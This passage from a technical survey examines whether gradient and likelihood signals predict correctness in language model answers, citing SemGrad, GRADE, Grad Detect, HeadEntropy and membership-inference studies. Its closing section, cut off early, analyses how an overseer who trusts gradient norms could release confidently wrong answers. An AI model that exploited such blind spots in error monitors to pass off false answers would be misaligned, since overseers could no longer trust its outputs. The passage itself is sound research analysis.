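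Later detectors use the same idea without rewriting the passage. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) considers alternatives for each token in its existing context, so it doesn't need to score many versions of the passage. It measures how many standard deviations the log-probability of the actual text lies above the average for text drawn from the model's predictions. *Glimpse* (2024) extends this method to commercial models that reveal only some of their token probabilities, by estimating the rest.

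The newer score is still called "conditional probability curvature", but we can compute it from the output probabilities without derivatives. For the Australian question, the average log-probability of the model's own answers is −0.80 and the standard deviation is 0.70. Sydney scores 0.63 and Canberra scores −1.15.

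## When the signal has predicted correct answers

A passage can closely resemble a model's own writing and still be false. To test more directly whether the gradient predicts correctness, researchers can ask a model questions with known answers, compute a gradient for each reply, and measure how well it separates right replies from wrong ones. Several groups ran such tests on language models in 2026 and reported AUROCs from below 0.5 to 0.96. The detectors with the highest AUROCs were also trained on questions with answers marked right or wrong.

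### SemGrad and its variants

In May 2026, *Gradients with Respect to Semantics Preserving Embeddings Tell the Uncertainty* introduced the SemGrad method and tested it on three open models with 4, 8 and 12 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, 11,313 trivia questions from TriviaQA and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA. An automatic grader marked each answer by comparing its meaning with a reference answer. These marks were used only to compute the AUROCs, not the scores.

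The simplest score, G-NLL, is the negative log-probability of the whole answer and takes no gradient. The researchers compared it with four gradient scores:

- ExGrad is the size of the gradient of that log-probability for the final layer's weights. The original ExGrad averages over all possible answers, which isn't feasible for free text, so this version uses only the answer the model gave.
- ParaGrad is the same, except that it multiplies each token's log-probability by the entropy of the model's prediction at that point.
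- SemGrad uses the entropy weights too, but differentiates with respect to the hidden states that represent the question.
- HybridGrad is a weighted average of ParaGrad and SemGrad.

The best rival without gradients was SAR, which samples several answers and gives more weight to the words and sentences that matter most to the meaning. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three models:

| Score | SciQ | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA | All |
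|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL (likelihood) | 0.750 | 0.838 | 0.605 | 0.731 |
| ExGrad | 0.743 | 0.834 | 0.641 | 0.739 |
| ParaGrad | 0.750 | 0.848 | 0.670 | 0.756 |
| SemGrad | 0.745 | 0.825 | 0.703 | 0.758 |
| HybridGrad | 0.753 | 0.839 | 0.705 | 0.766 |
| SAR | 0.749 | 0.841 | 0.670 | 0.753 |

Almost all the improvement over the likelihood is on TruthfulQA. On SciQ and TriviaQA, no gradient score beat the likelihood by more than about 0.01. The closed form for the final layer would lead us to expect such small gains from ExGrad and ParaGrad, since they contain only the output probabilities and the final hidden states.

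ParaGrad's average advantage over ExGrad, 0.017, comes from the entropy weights, which are meant to keep predictable words from diluting the words that give the answer. If the model chooses among three cities with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80. For a word it is nearly sure of, with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.11, so that word counts about a seventh as much. The researchers didn't apply the same weights to the plain likelihood, which might have gained as much.

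The weights also make confident errors harder to detect. For the question about the capital of Australia, raising the probability of the wrong answer, Sydney, from 0.7 to 0.98 makes the final-layer gradient norm about 15 times smaller. With the entropy weight, the norm becomes about 110 times smaller.

### Questions with several valid answers

The SemGrad paper argues that parameter gradients are misleading when a question has more than one valid answer. As with ambiguous inputs, even a perfectly trained model has to divide its probability between the answers, so the gradient for each one stays nonzero. A large norm may therefore mean only that the model gives probability to more than one valid answer.

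They propose measuring how much the answer depends on the exact representation of the question. If a model knows a subject, rewording the question without changing its meaning should hardly affect the probabilities of the answers. SemGrad estimates this with

$$\frac{1}{d}\,\Big\lVert \nabla_{h} \sum_t \omega_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \Big\rVert_1,$$

where $h$ contains the $d$ numbers that represent the question, $\omega_t$ is the entropy weight for token $t$, and the norm adds up absolute values. The weights count as constants when the program differentiates.

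Suppose two models are asked to name a large Australian city, and both give Sydney and Melbourne a probability of one half. With a feature length of 2, the final-layer parameter gradient for Sydney has a norm of 1.41 in both models. When one coordinate of the question's representation changes, the difference between the two logits changes at a rate of 0.1 in the first model, so the derivative of Sydney's log-probability is $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$. In the second model, the rate is 4 and the derivative is 2, so the same small change would shift its even split much further toward one city.

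SemGrad needs hidden states that represent a question's meaning more than its wording. To find them, the researchers had another language model write five paraphrases of every question. They looked for the token position where paraphrases had similar hidden states and different questions had dissimilar ones. In two models, the best position was a formatting marker just after the user's text, and in the third it was the last token of the text. SemGrad uses the upper half of the layers at that position, except the last layer. Positions that preserved meaning better also gave better AUROCs. This search requires no correct answers, so SemGrad ranks answers without ground truth.

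The results support only part of the argument. ExGrad's AUROC was 0.19 lower on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, but the likelihood's was 0.23 lower, so the drop isn't specific to gradients. SemGrad's was 0.12 lower. The datasets also differ in more than the number of valid answers, because many TruthfulQA questions target common misconceptions. A test that isolates the effect would have to vary the number of valid answers while keeping the subject and difficulty fixed.

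SemGrad can't be strictly independent of how sharply the model's probability is concentrated, although the researchers describe it that way. Gradients with respect to hidden states also start from the gap between the probabilities and the label, so they tend to shrink as confidence rises. If the second model gave Sydney a probability of 0.98 and the rate stayed at 4, the derivative would fall from 2 to 0.08. A model that is very confident in a false answer will often give it for every paraphrase, and SemGrad will then treat that answer as reliable.

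HybridGrad gives ParaGrad a weight of $e^{-\bar\omega}$ and SemGrad the rest, where $\bar\omega$ is the answer's average entropy per token. At an average entropy of 0.1, ParaGrad gets 90% of the weight, and at 1 it gets 37%. The score therefore relies more on ParaGrad's parameter gradients when the model's predictions are concentrated and more on SemGrad when they are spread out.

### Near-chance results on the same questions

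Grünefeld and colleagues also used TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, but their results look very different. They tested their two estimates, the squared gradient norm and the output variance $p(1-p)$, on four models, from OLMo 1B to Phi-4, all compressed to use less memory. For each estimate, they trained a logistic regression on marked answers to predict whether an answer was correct, and measured its AUROC.

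The gradient norm alone reached 0.52 on TriviaQA and 0.55 on TruthfulQA. The output variance, which needs no gradient, reached 0.60 on both. Combining the two gave 0.61 on TriviaQA and 0.63 on TruthfulQA. The latter was the best result on that dataset, although the combination had two inputs to learn from and every other score had one.

Adding the gradient norm to the output variance raised the AUROC on TruthfulQA by 0.027, with a 95% interval of 0.002 to 0.054. On TriviaQA the gain was 0.006, which could have been chance. The gain on TruthfulQA came from two of the four models:

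| Model | Output variance | Gradient norm | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| OLMo 1B | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Phi-4 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

On TriviaQA, Phi-4's gradient norm had an AUROC of 0.42. A logistic regression with one input learns from the labels whether larger values go with right or wrong answers, so an AUROC below 0.5 suggests that the relationship it learned often failed on the test questions.

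On TriviaQA, the ExGrad score from SemGrad's designers reached 0.83, while Grünefeld and colleagues' norm reached 0.52. This gap doesn't establish that ExGrad uses a better gradient, because the two studies also report different results for scores that both tested, including P(True) and semantic entropy. For P(True), the model judges its own answer, and the score is the probability it gives to "True". *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that semantic entropy is computed by sampling several answers, grouping those that a second model judges to have the same meaning, and taking the entropy over the groups.

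| Score | TriviaQA, SemGrad tests | TriviaQA, Grünefeld and colleagues | TruthfulQA, SemGrad tests | TruthfulQA, Grünefeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Parameter gradient | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Semantic entropy's score on TriviaQA differs by 0.25 between the studies, which is more than the whole range of scores in the first table. Kamat and colleagues tested it on TriviaQA with eleven other models and got AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.81, much closer to the SemGrad figure.

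The experiments differ in several ways that could matter. The SemGrad researchers differentiated log-probabilities and took parameter gradients only from the final layer. Grünefeld and colleagues included earlier layers. They also differentiated raw probabilities, which can make very doubtful words look safe. The graders differed too, since Grünefeld and colleagues used a language model as the judge. Their models were also smaller on average, and compressing a model may alter its probabilities.

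Most of the gap probably has little to do with gradients. Output variance and plain likelihood both depend only on output probabilities, yet output variance scored 0.60 on TriviaQA and likelihood scored 0.84 in the SemGrad tests. Grünefeld and colleagues attribute their weak TriviaQA results to factual recall, where a model can be equally confident in right and wrong answers. That may be true of the models they tested, but it can't be true of TriviaQA in general if likelihood predicts correctness so well in the SemGrad tests.

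### GRADE and Grad Detect

Two other methods did better by learning from labelled examples, and neither uses the gradient's size. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures how many independent directions a gradient spreads over. It does this for one weight matrix in each of the network's feed-forward blocks, which many researchers regard as its main store of facts. One version runs before the model answers and differentiates the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. The other runs afterwards and uses the answer as the label.

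The measure is the stable rank. If the singular values, which give the strength of the gradient in each direction, are $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, the first version computes

$$\frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots + \lambda_n}{\lambda_1}.$$

The second version squares the values first. Without squaring, singular values of 10, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of 1.2, while 4, 4 and 4 give 3. Making the gradient 100 times smaller changes neither result. The idea is that an update spread over many directions, relative to what the question has activated in the network, indicates a larger gap in the model's knowledge.

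The hidden states of longer inputs also spread over more directions, so Wang and colleagues divide the gradient's stable rank by the stable rank of the hidden states in the same block. On questions that a Llama model answered wrongly even with documents supplied, the correlation with input length was 0.59 for the hidden states' rank, 0.36 for the gradient's rank and 0.18 for the ratio.

The tests of GRADE covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and six sets of questions on trivia, general knowledge and mathematics. In all 18 combinations of model and question set, the better version of GRADE had a higher AUROC (0.76 to 0.96) than every baseline, beating the best one by 0.03 to 0.26. The version that runs before the answer did best on simple factual questions, and the other did best on most tasks that need several steps of reasoning. Picking the better version after seeing the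 results somewhat overstates GRADE's performance.

GRADE depends on ground truth at its last step. To make the training data, Wang and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, checked them against the correct one, and labelled the question answerable if the model was right often enough. They then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict that label from the ratios for all the layers. Replacing the probe with a threshold on the average ratio or on one layer's ratio gave clearly worse results. The size of the ratios barely distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Their pattern across layers did distinguish them, but the probe needed marked answers to learn which patterns indicated an answerable question.

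Kamat and colleagues' method, Grad Detect, uses labels twice. It first compares each fixed-reply gradient with averages computed from labelled answers, layer by layer, using cosine similarity, which ignores the gradients' lengths. A small network then learns from more labelled answers to predict the outcome.

Grad Detect was tested on eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, using TriviaQA, SciQ, TruthfulQA and PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects. Each test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Grad Detect identified which were right with an accuracy of 71% to 78% and AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.86. On TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.07 to 0.08 higher than the model's confidence achieved and 0.05 to 0.07 higher than semantic entropy achieved. Predicting whether the model would decline to answer was much easier, with an accuracy of 94% or more.

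The useful signal seems to be repeated throughout the network rather than concentrated near the output. The last five layers alone retained 98% to 99% of the full accuracy, and the first five alone retained 96% to 97%. Kamat and colleagues report that the last five layers hold over 97% of the useful signal, but the first five hold nearly as much.

A gradient for "Sure" also contains nothing about the answer the model gave. If a model answers "Sydney" the first time and "Canberra" the second, Grad Detect gives both answers the same score. This problem didn't arise in the experiments because each model gave only its most probable answer. The version of GRADE that runs before the answer has the same limitation. Both detectors assess the question, so they may partly learn which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong. A classifier given only the question's wording would show how much of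 the result this explains, but the main comparisons in the two papers don't include one.

Grad Detect did about as well on TruthfulQA as on TriviaQA, while the unlabelled scores in the SemGrad tests did much worse on TruthfulQA. Labels could explain the difference, because a detector trained on them can learn that models often get questions about popular misconceptions wrong. The evidence is thin, though, because TruthfulQA has only 817 questions, and Kamat and colleagues had to discard some to balance the groups and split the rest between reference gradients and training.

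### Variance and the direction of the signal

A study of reinforcement learning helps explain why unlabelled gradients work only sometimes. GRPO, a common method for training models to reason, samples several answers to each problem and rewards the correct ones. It then divides the update for each problem by the standard deviation of that problem's rewards. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this division helps because the reward variance indicates how sharply the training objective curves for that problem.

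If a model solves a problem with probability $\pi$ and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reward's variance is $\pi(1-\pi)$. For a simplified model in which each problem has one correct answer, Ge and colleagues proved that the curvature of the expected reward is at most a constant times this variance. They also tested the connection in language models trained on mathematics problems, using the diagonal of the Fisher information as a substitute for curvature. The rank correlation between the variance and this substitute was 0.41 when they measured both at the same point in training, and close to zero when they measured them at different points.

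So the Fisher information is related to how the model performs on a problem, but the variance it tracks is the same for opposite success rates. The variance is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$ whether the model solves a problem 10% or 90% of the time, and 0.25 if it solves it 50% of the time. Even a perfect measure of variance couldn't distinguish problems the model consistently gets right from those it consistently gets wrong.

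Whether a low variance suggests high accuracy then depends on the mix of problems. Suppose 100 problems all have a variance of 0.09. If the model solves 80 of them 90% of the time and the other 20 10% of the time, its average accuracy is 74%, which is higher than on problems it solves half the time. If the numbers are reversed, its average accuracy is 26%, which is lower. The variances are the same in both cases, so someone has to mark some answers to find out which case applies.

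### Conditions for success

Gradient size can predict correctness if the model is usually right when it is confident. A model that has learned many popular misconceptions does not meet this condition. The SemGrad researchers compared the entropy of correct answers with that of all answers for one of their models. On TriviaQA, few confident answers were wrong. SciQ had more confident errors, and almost every score had a lower AUROC there. ParaGrad, which mainly reflects how concentrated the prediction is, did best on TriviaQA.

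The signal also predicts correctness better when the question has one short answer, since uncertainty about which valid answer to give looks like uncertainty about the facts. According to the SemGrad paper, the method may do worse on long answers because many correct but uninformative words dilute the gradient. The paper suggests splitting a long answer into separate claims and scoring each one. This would make the scores more comparable, but it requires a reliable way to split the text.

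The questions and the model must also resemble those used to calibrate the detector. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one set of questions and tested them on others. The version of GRADE that uses the complete answer transferred best, while the version that runs before the model answers lost much more accuracy. On TriviaQA, a GRADE probe trained on short inputs had an AUROC of 0.80 on long ones, compared with 0.83 for a classifier trained on hidden states, although GRADE did better in most of these transfers.

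Transfer between models was worse. Grünefeld and colleagues trained a detector on the gradient norms of three models and applied it to the fourth, repeating this for each model. The average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA. Dividing the norms by the size of the parameters, which should put the models on a more similar scale, gave 0.46 on both. Adding the output variance didn't help on average either.

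In some cases, the relationship between gradient norm and error reversed. The detector trained on the other three models had an AUROC of 0.37 for Phi-4 on TruthfulQA, so it tended to rank Phi-4's correct answers as more likely to be wrong than its incorrect ones. Reversing the ranking would give 0.63, the same as the detector trained on Phi-4's own labels. The gradient norm was informative in both cases, but it would have misled a user who assumed that a large norm always indicates an error.

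Labels are necessary to check the direction of the signal and to choose a threshold. Suppose a company will accept a 5% error rate and has 500 labeled answers from its own model. If the 200 with the smallest gradients include 10 errors, it could accept new answers with gradients in that range, provided the questions stay similar. A method like SemGrad can rank the 500 answers without using the labels, but the ranking doesn't show whether the first 200 contain 10 errors or 100.

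### The advantage over likelihood

A program obtains an answer's likelihood while generating it, but a gradient also requires at least a backward pass through part of the network. SemGrad added 0.20 to 0.26 seconds per question to a generation time of 0.15 to 0.21 seconds, which is still faster than methods that sample many answers. Grünefeld and colleagues' gradient took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, compared with 3 to 11 seconds for their sampling methods.

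For questions with a single answer, the case for computing a gradient is weak. The best gradient score in the SemGrad tests improved on the likelihood by 0.003 on SciQ and 0.010 on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, ExGrad improved on it by 0.035, but averaging the length-adjusted log-probabilities of ten sampled answers did slightly better (0.648 against 0.641) and needs no gradient. So part of ExGrad's improvement may come from comparing it with a likelihood that isn't adjusted for length.

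SemGrad is more likely to add something new. It beat that length-adjusted score by 0.054 and SAR by 0.033 on TruthfulQA, and it measures how the answer depends on the question, which the probabilities of a single answer don't show. But repeated answers to paraphrased questions would show some of the same instability.

GRADE and Grad Detect beat confidence and entropy by larger margins, but those baselines were not trained on the marked answers. Classifiers trained on hidden states are a fairer comparison. GRADE beat one such classifier in all 18 of its main tests, and Grad Detect beat another on TriviaQA for all eleven models. The classifier that Grad Detect beat may have been weak, though, since its AUROC was lower than that of plain confidence for every model.

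To measure what gradients add, we would need to train the same classifier twice on the same marked answers, first with only the likelihood, the entropy, the answer's length and the question's wording as inputs, and then with the gradient as well. Grünefeld and colleagues came closest to this. They added the gradient norm to the output variance and gained 0.027 on one set of questions and almost nothing on the other.

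## When the signal follows familiarity and not truth

A small self-labelled gradient means that an answer fits what training has made likely. The gradient can predict correctness because many such answers are also true. To find out whether a detector responds to truth or only to familiarity, we need cases where familiar answers are false or true answers are unfamiliar.

### Familiar or unfamiliar, right or wrong

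The table gives an example of each combination, with the final-layer gradient norm we would expect for a feature length of 2.

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | "Paris" as the capital of France, with a probability of 0.98. Norm: 0.05 | "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, with a probability of 0.98. Norm: 0.05 |
| **Unfamiliar** | A valid but unusual step in a proof, with a probability of 0.1. Norm: 2.55 | A guess at a little-known person's birthday, with a probability of 1 in 365. Norm: 2.00 |

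A detector that treats a large norm as a sign of error handles Paris and the birthday correctly. But it wrongly accepts Sydney and wrongly rejects the valid proof step, which has a larger norm than the random guess. It can also accept outdated facts, since a model can name a former prime minister as confidently as it did when the answer was true.

A model that always gives its most probable answer seldom produces unfamiliar truths, because a more conventional answer is more probable. Unfamiliar truths matter when a program samples answers, or when someone uses the gradient to score an argument written by a person or another model. Suppose the model gives the remaining 0.9 probability to the usual proof step, which is invalid in this case. The gradient norm for that step is 0.28, so a program that keeps the step with the smaller gradient will keep the invalid one.

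How good a detector looks can therefore depend on the mix of cases in the test set. For example, a test set might contain 100 answers with the norms in the table: 70 familiar and right, 5 unfamiliar and right, 5 familiar and wrong, and 20 unfamiliar and wrong. Counting ties as half, the AUROC is 0.84. If 20 of the errors are familiar and 5 are unfamiliar instead, the AUROC drops to 0.56, although accuracy is still 75%.

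### Why training produces plausible falsehoods

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain false answers by comparing two tasks: writing valid statements and recognizing them. Any language model can do the second task after a fashion, by accepting every statement whose probability exceeds a threshold. They test this imagined classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

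$$\text{share of false output} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta.$$

$V$ and $E$ are the sets of valid and false statements, and the ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when a question has many wrong answers. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model is from being calibrated at the threshold, and ordinary cross-entropy training tends to make it small. When both terms are small, if the classifier would misjudge 10% of statements, the model should produce falsehoods about 20% of the time or more.

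Birthdays are hard to classify because no pattern connects a name to a date. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong before any further training. The share of facts seen once estimates the share the model has never seen. The model has learned what a birthday looks like, so its guesses are plausible. When the researchers asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different wrong dates.

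These errors fall in the bottom right cell of the table. The model spreads its probability over many dates, so the gradient is large and a detector has a good chance of catching them.

Popular misconceptions have another cause. The theorem does not cover them because it applies only to training text without falsehoods, and Kalai and colleagues discuss them separately under "garbage in, garbage out". Cross-entropy is lowest when a model matches its training text. The model that learned about Australia from nine false documents and one true one is perfectly calibrated to them, so its gradient on the false answer is small.

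Later training corrects some misconceptions, but it can also encourage guessing. Most of the benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give one point for a correct answer and none for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right therefore has an expected score of 0.3, more than the zero for abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for errors. With $t = 0.9$, the penalty is 9 points and the same guess has an expected score of −6. They also reproduce a chart on which GPT-4 was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, so a finished chatbot's high confidence may be weaker evidence that its answer is correct than the same confidence in the model it started from.

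### Confident errors despite knowledge

A model can also be confidently wrong about something it usually gets right. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model answered correctly over repeated attempts. They then put each question in a slightly different setting: a child asking for help with a school project, or two students preparing for a test, in text with small mistakes. When the model answered wrongly, they measured its certainty by the probability of the first answer token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy.

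For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers, but between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. With the child's prompt, about 20% of the errors from the base version of Mistral 7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruction-tuned version, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9, which would give a final-layer norm of 0.28 or less if one other token took the remaining probability.

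These errors were partly systematic. For Llama on trivia questions, the sets of confident errors in the two settings overlapped by 27%, compared with about 4% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size. Many correct answers also had low certainty, even though the model reliably produced them.

Simhi and colleagues excluded errors that the model makes consistently and still found confident errors. Because of that exclusion, their experiment doesn't measure how common the Sydney case is. *HACK* (2025) also separates whether a model's parameters contain the right answer from how certain the model is of the answer it gives.

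### A trained judgement that rises with consistent errors

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, studied errors that a model repeats. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict whether it could answer a question correctly, using its successes and failures as labels. The prediction is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". They kept the 1,149 of 5,000 trivia questions for which all 16 sampled answers were wrong, and measured how often the most common wrong answer came up.

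| Share of samples giving the most frequent wrong answer | Average judgement | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 0.41 | 840 |
| 20% to 40% | 0.49 | 178 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.57 | 71 |
| 60% to 80% | 0.59 | 29 |
| Over 80% | 0.81 | 31 |

The judgement was higher when the model's errors were more consistent, although the model was wrong every time. The rank correlation was weak (0.24), and the top group has only 31 questions. Relying on consistency is reasonable in general, since answers that a model repeats are more often right. It fails on this set because the researchers removed every question that the model ever got right.

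The judgement is a learned response, not a gradient, so the result doesn't directly measure what a gradient would do. We can infer part of it from the algebra. If the samples reflect the model's probabilities and the answer is a single token, then for a feature length of 2, an answer that appears in at least 80% of samples has a final-layer gradient norm of at most 0.57, and one that appears in at most 20% has a norm of at least 1.6. The consistent errors would therefore also look safer if judged by the final-layer gradient. The experiment provides no evidence about earlier layers.

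In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues put short texts in front of 1,460 questions, after removing any text that contained the correct answer. Incorrect sentences on the subject raised the average judgement from 0.60 to 0.77, while accuracy fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.7%. Correct sentences raised the judgement less, to 0.68, but increased accuracy to 51.0%. Unrelated words cut the judgement to 0.18 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Related material thus made the model appear to know more, whether or not the material was true. Fu and colleagues did not run the same tests on the model before its judgement training, so this sensitivity could have come from that training or from the original model.

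They also found that teaching a model new facts can make its confidence less reliable. After ordinary training on 5,000 trivia questions, accuracy on those questions rose from 68.0% to 87.4%, but accuracy on new ones fell from 67.2% to 54.6%. On the new questions, the AUROC for predicting correctness from the answer's probability fell from 0.730 to 0.541. A gradient detector that depends on the same probabilities would probably have gotten worse too.

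A falsehood might leave some other trace inside the model. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) tested this with models trained to accept false facts in a specially marked part of the prompt. An internal readout of falsity was no higher for these facts than for true facts that the model recalled honestly. The readout was far higher for the same false facts in the original model, which rejected them. So even a tool designed to detect falsehoods can fail to distinguish a falsehood that a model has learned to accept from something it knows. This readout isn't a gradient norm either, and another measure might still find a difference.

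### Settled attention

Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, make the link between familiarity and truth an explicit hypothesis. They suggest that a correct answer rests on associations that training has reinforced, and that further training would barely change the attention patterns that carry them. An attention head is a component that decides how much weight to give each earlier token. If the weights are $a_1, a_2, \dots$, their sensitivity to small changes in the underlying scores is

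$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\mathrm{diag}(a) - aa^{\top}\big) = 1 - \sum_i a_i^2 = 1 - e^{-H_2},$$

where $H_2 = -\log \sum_i a_i^2$ is a measure of how spread out the weights are. This is the same matrix that appears in the Fisher information, with attention weights in place of answer probabilities. A head with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 0.04, and one that divides its attention equally among four tokens scores 0.75. The method, HeadEntropy, averages the score over tokens and heads and treats a high average as a sign of error. It needs no label and no backward pass.

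The method's average AUROC across five models and five question sets was 0.736, compared with 0.685 for the best other training-free method. It did best on mathematics (0.879) and medical exam questions (0.806), and worst (0.632) on FEVER, which asks whether claims are true given the evidence. On FEVER and TriviaQA, a method that compares attention to the prompt with attention to the generated text did slightly better.

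To test the hypothesis, Ostmeier and colleagues followed OLMo-2 1B through five stages of its original training. They gave it 1,000 trivia questions with the correct answers and identified the 10% whose answers gained the most probability between one stage and the next. On those questions, attention became slightly more concentrated than on the rest. The effect was about 0.0035 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it appeared at every stage.

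This supports the claim that learning an association settles attention, but every answer in the experiment was correct, so it doesn't test whether settled associations tend to be true. Running the same test with popular wrong answers would show whether attention settles just as much when a model learns a misconception. The formula allows this, since a head that puts 0.98 of its weight on one token scores 0.04 whether or not that token is misleading.

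The assumption could also fail in the other direction. A head may need to average over many tokens, and it will then score high even if training has thoroughly settled it. A head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens gets the maximum score, $1 - 1/n$, which is 0.75 for four tokens and 0.99 for 100. A sound new argument may also combine ideas that rarely occurred together in training. Ostmeier and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a real update also depends on the gradient that reaches each head, which they do not measure.

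Ostmeier and colleagues open with a parent who asks whether to give a 500 mg aspirin tablet to someone who has a fever and weighs 24 kg. The model correctly calculates a dose and recommends half a tablet. This advice is dangerous because the weight implies a child, and aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome in children with a fever. They suggest that attention for the dose calculation is settled, while attention linking the weight to this risk remains diffuse. But if a model had never learned about the risk, there might be no diffuse attention to detect, and the familiar calculation would make the answer look safe.

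### Detecting training data

Privacy researchers use gradients to measure something close to familiarity. In membership inference, they try to tell whether a particular text was in a model's training data. *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) argues that a large gradient means a model would need major retuning to fit an example, so the example was probably not in the training data. It summarizes each gradient with seven numbers that earlier work on uncertainty used as signs of error, and treats them as signs of novelty instead.

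The label in these studies is the text's own next token, so the gradient isn't self-labelled. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Unfamiliar to Familiar*, trained a language model repeatedly on books it had not seen, and found that the updates became smaller and sparser as the books became familiar. Their detector summarizes the size, position and concentration of each text's gradients, then uses a small classifier, trained on labelled examples, to identify training data. It achieved AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.99 on four collections. Removing the features that describe size lowered the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02, so most of the information was also available in the other gradient features.

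Those collections may make the task too easy. In WikiMIA, for example, the unfamiliar articles date from after the model's training, so a classifier could partly be learning to recognize newer subjects. When the familiar and unfamiliar texts were more alike, Zhang and colleagues got AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.65 on Wikipedia and 0.57 to 0.59 on general web pages. A classifier trained on one collection and tested on another reached only 0.66 to 0.68.

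*Pandora's White-Box* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested the plain norm on seven models, using texts from the training and validation portions of the same collection. The norm of the parameter gradient did not distinguish the two. The largest entry in the gradient for the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words, did somewhat better, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.65. A logistic regression trained on the norms of every layer reached 0.56 to 0.79.

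The norm could still reflect familiarity despite the weak results. A validation text from the same source can fit what the model has learned almost as well as a training text does, even though the model wasn't trained on it. The norm seems to be a better measure of this fit than of whether that exact text was in the training data. None of these experiments accounts for whether the texts are true, so a page of misinformation in the training data counts as a member just like an encyclopedia article.

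### The matched-statement test

To separate the two readings, researchers would need true and false statements that are equally familiar to the model. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Train a model on pairs of competing statements, one true and one false, that appear equally often and in similar wording.
2. Keep the pairs to which the trained model gives nearly equal probabilities, token by token.
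3. Compute the gradient for each statement, using its own text as the label.
4. Calculate the AUROC of the gradient norm for separating the false statements from the true ones.

If the gradient measures only familiarity, the AUROC should be about 0.5. The closed form nearly guarantees this for the final layer, because the norm there depends only on the probabilities and the feature length. The main question is whether earlier layers separate the statements.

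The true statements also need some connection to the rest of the training data. If an invented city is the capital in one document and isn't in another, and nothing else in the data depends on it, no calculation on the model could show which document is right. If other texts describe the city's parliament or embassies, a gradient that picks out the true statement could be responding to its agreement with those texts. A second set of false statements, with equally consistent supporting texts, would show whether the signal follows truth or coherence.

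No published study appears to have run this test with gradients. Kamat and colleagues tested their detector on popular misconceptions, but they trained it on labeled answers and did not match the statements by probability or training frequency.

The closest study is *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026), which measured probabilities instead of gradients. In the main experiments, Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the training data the errors were random, and in the other they followed a single false rule for each type of problem. Krestnikov then added up the probabilities of the correct solution and every wrong solution the error generator could have produced, and calculated the correct solution's share.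 A model that copied the training frequencies would score 50%.

With random errors, the largest model (86 million parameters) gave the correct solution a 59.0% share, while smaller models showed no preference for it. With a consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8%, or between 46.7% and 49.3% when the solutions had equal length. The models therefore did not filter out a consistent falsehood, except when the rule altered only the first multiplication. In that case, the largest model gave the correct solution a 55.6% share.

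Krestnikov also explains how an experiment can exaggerate a preference for truth. Suppose half the documents give the right answer and the other half are divided equally among four wrong ones. A model that copies these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong one 0.125. The final-layer norm is 1.12 for the right answer and 2.06 for each wrong one, so a smaller norm seems to indicate truth. If all the wrong documents give the same answer, both answers have a probability of 0.5 and a norm of 1.41. The norms differed in the first case only because the errors were spread over several answers.

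## How the signal could mislead overseers

Suppose an overseer, who could be an employee or another program, decides which of a language model's answers a company releases. The overseer has no answer key, but sees a gradient norm beside each answer and releases those with small norms. This may work well at first, because the norm predicts errors for some models and questions. But the policy depends on several inferences that can fail.

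### Inferences that fail

A small self-labelled gradient shows that an answer is stable, but a familiar false answer can be as stable as a familiar true one. Asking the question again offers little protection, because a model that gives a false answer a probability of 0.95 will produce it five times in a row about 77% of the time.

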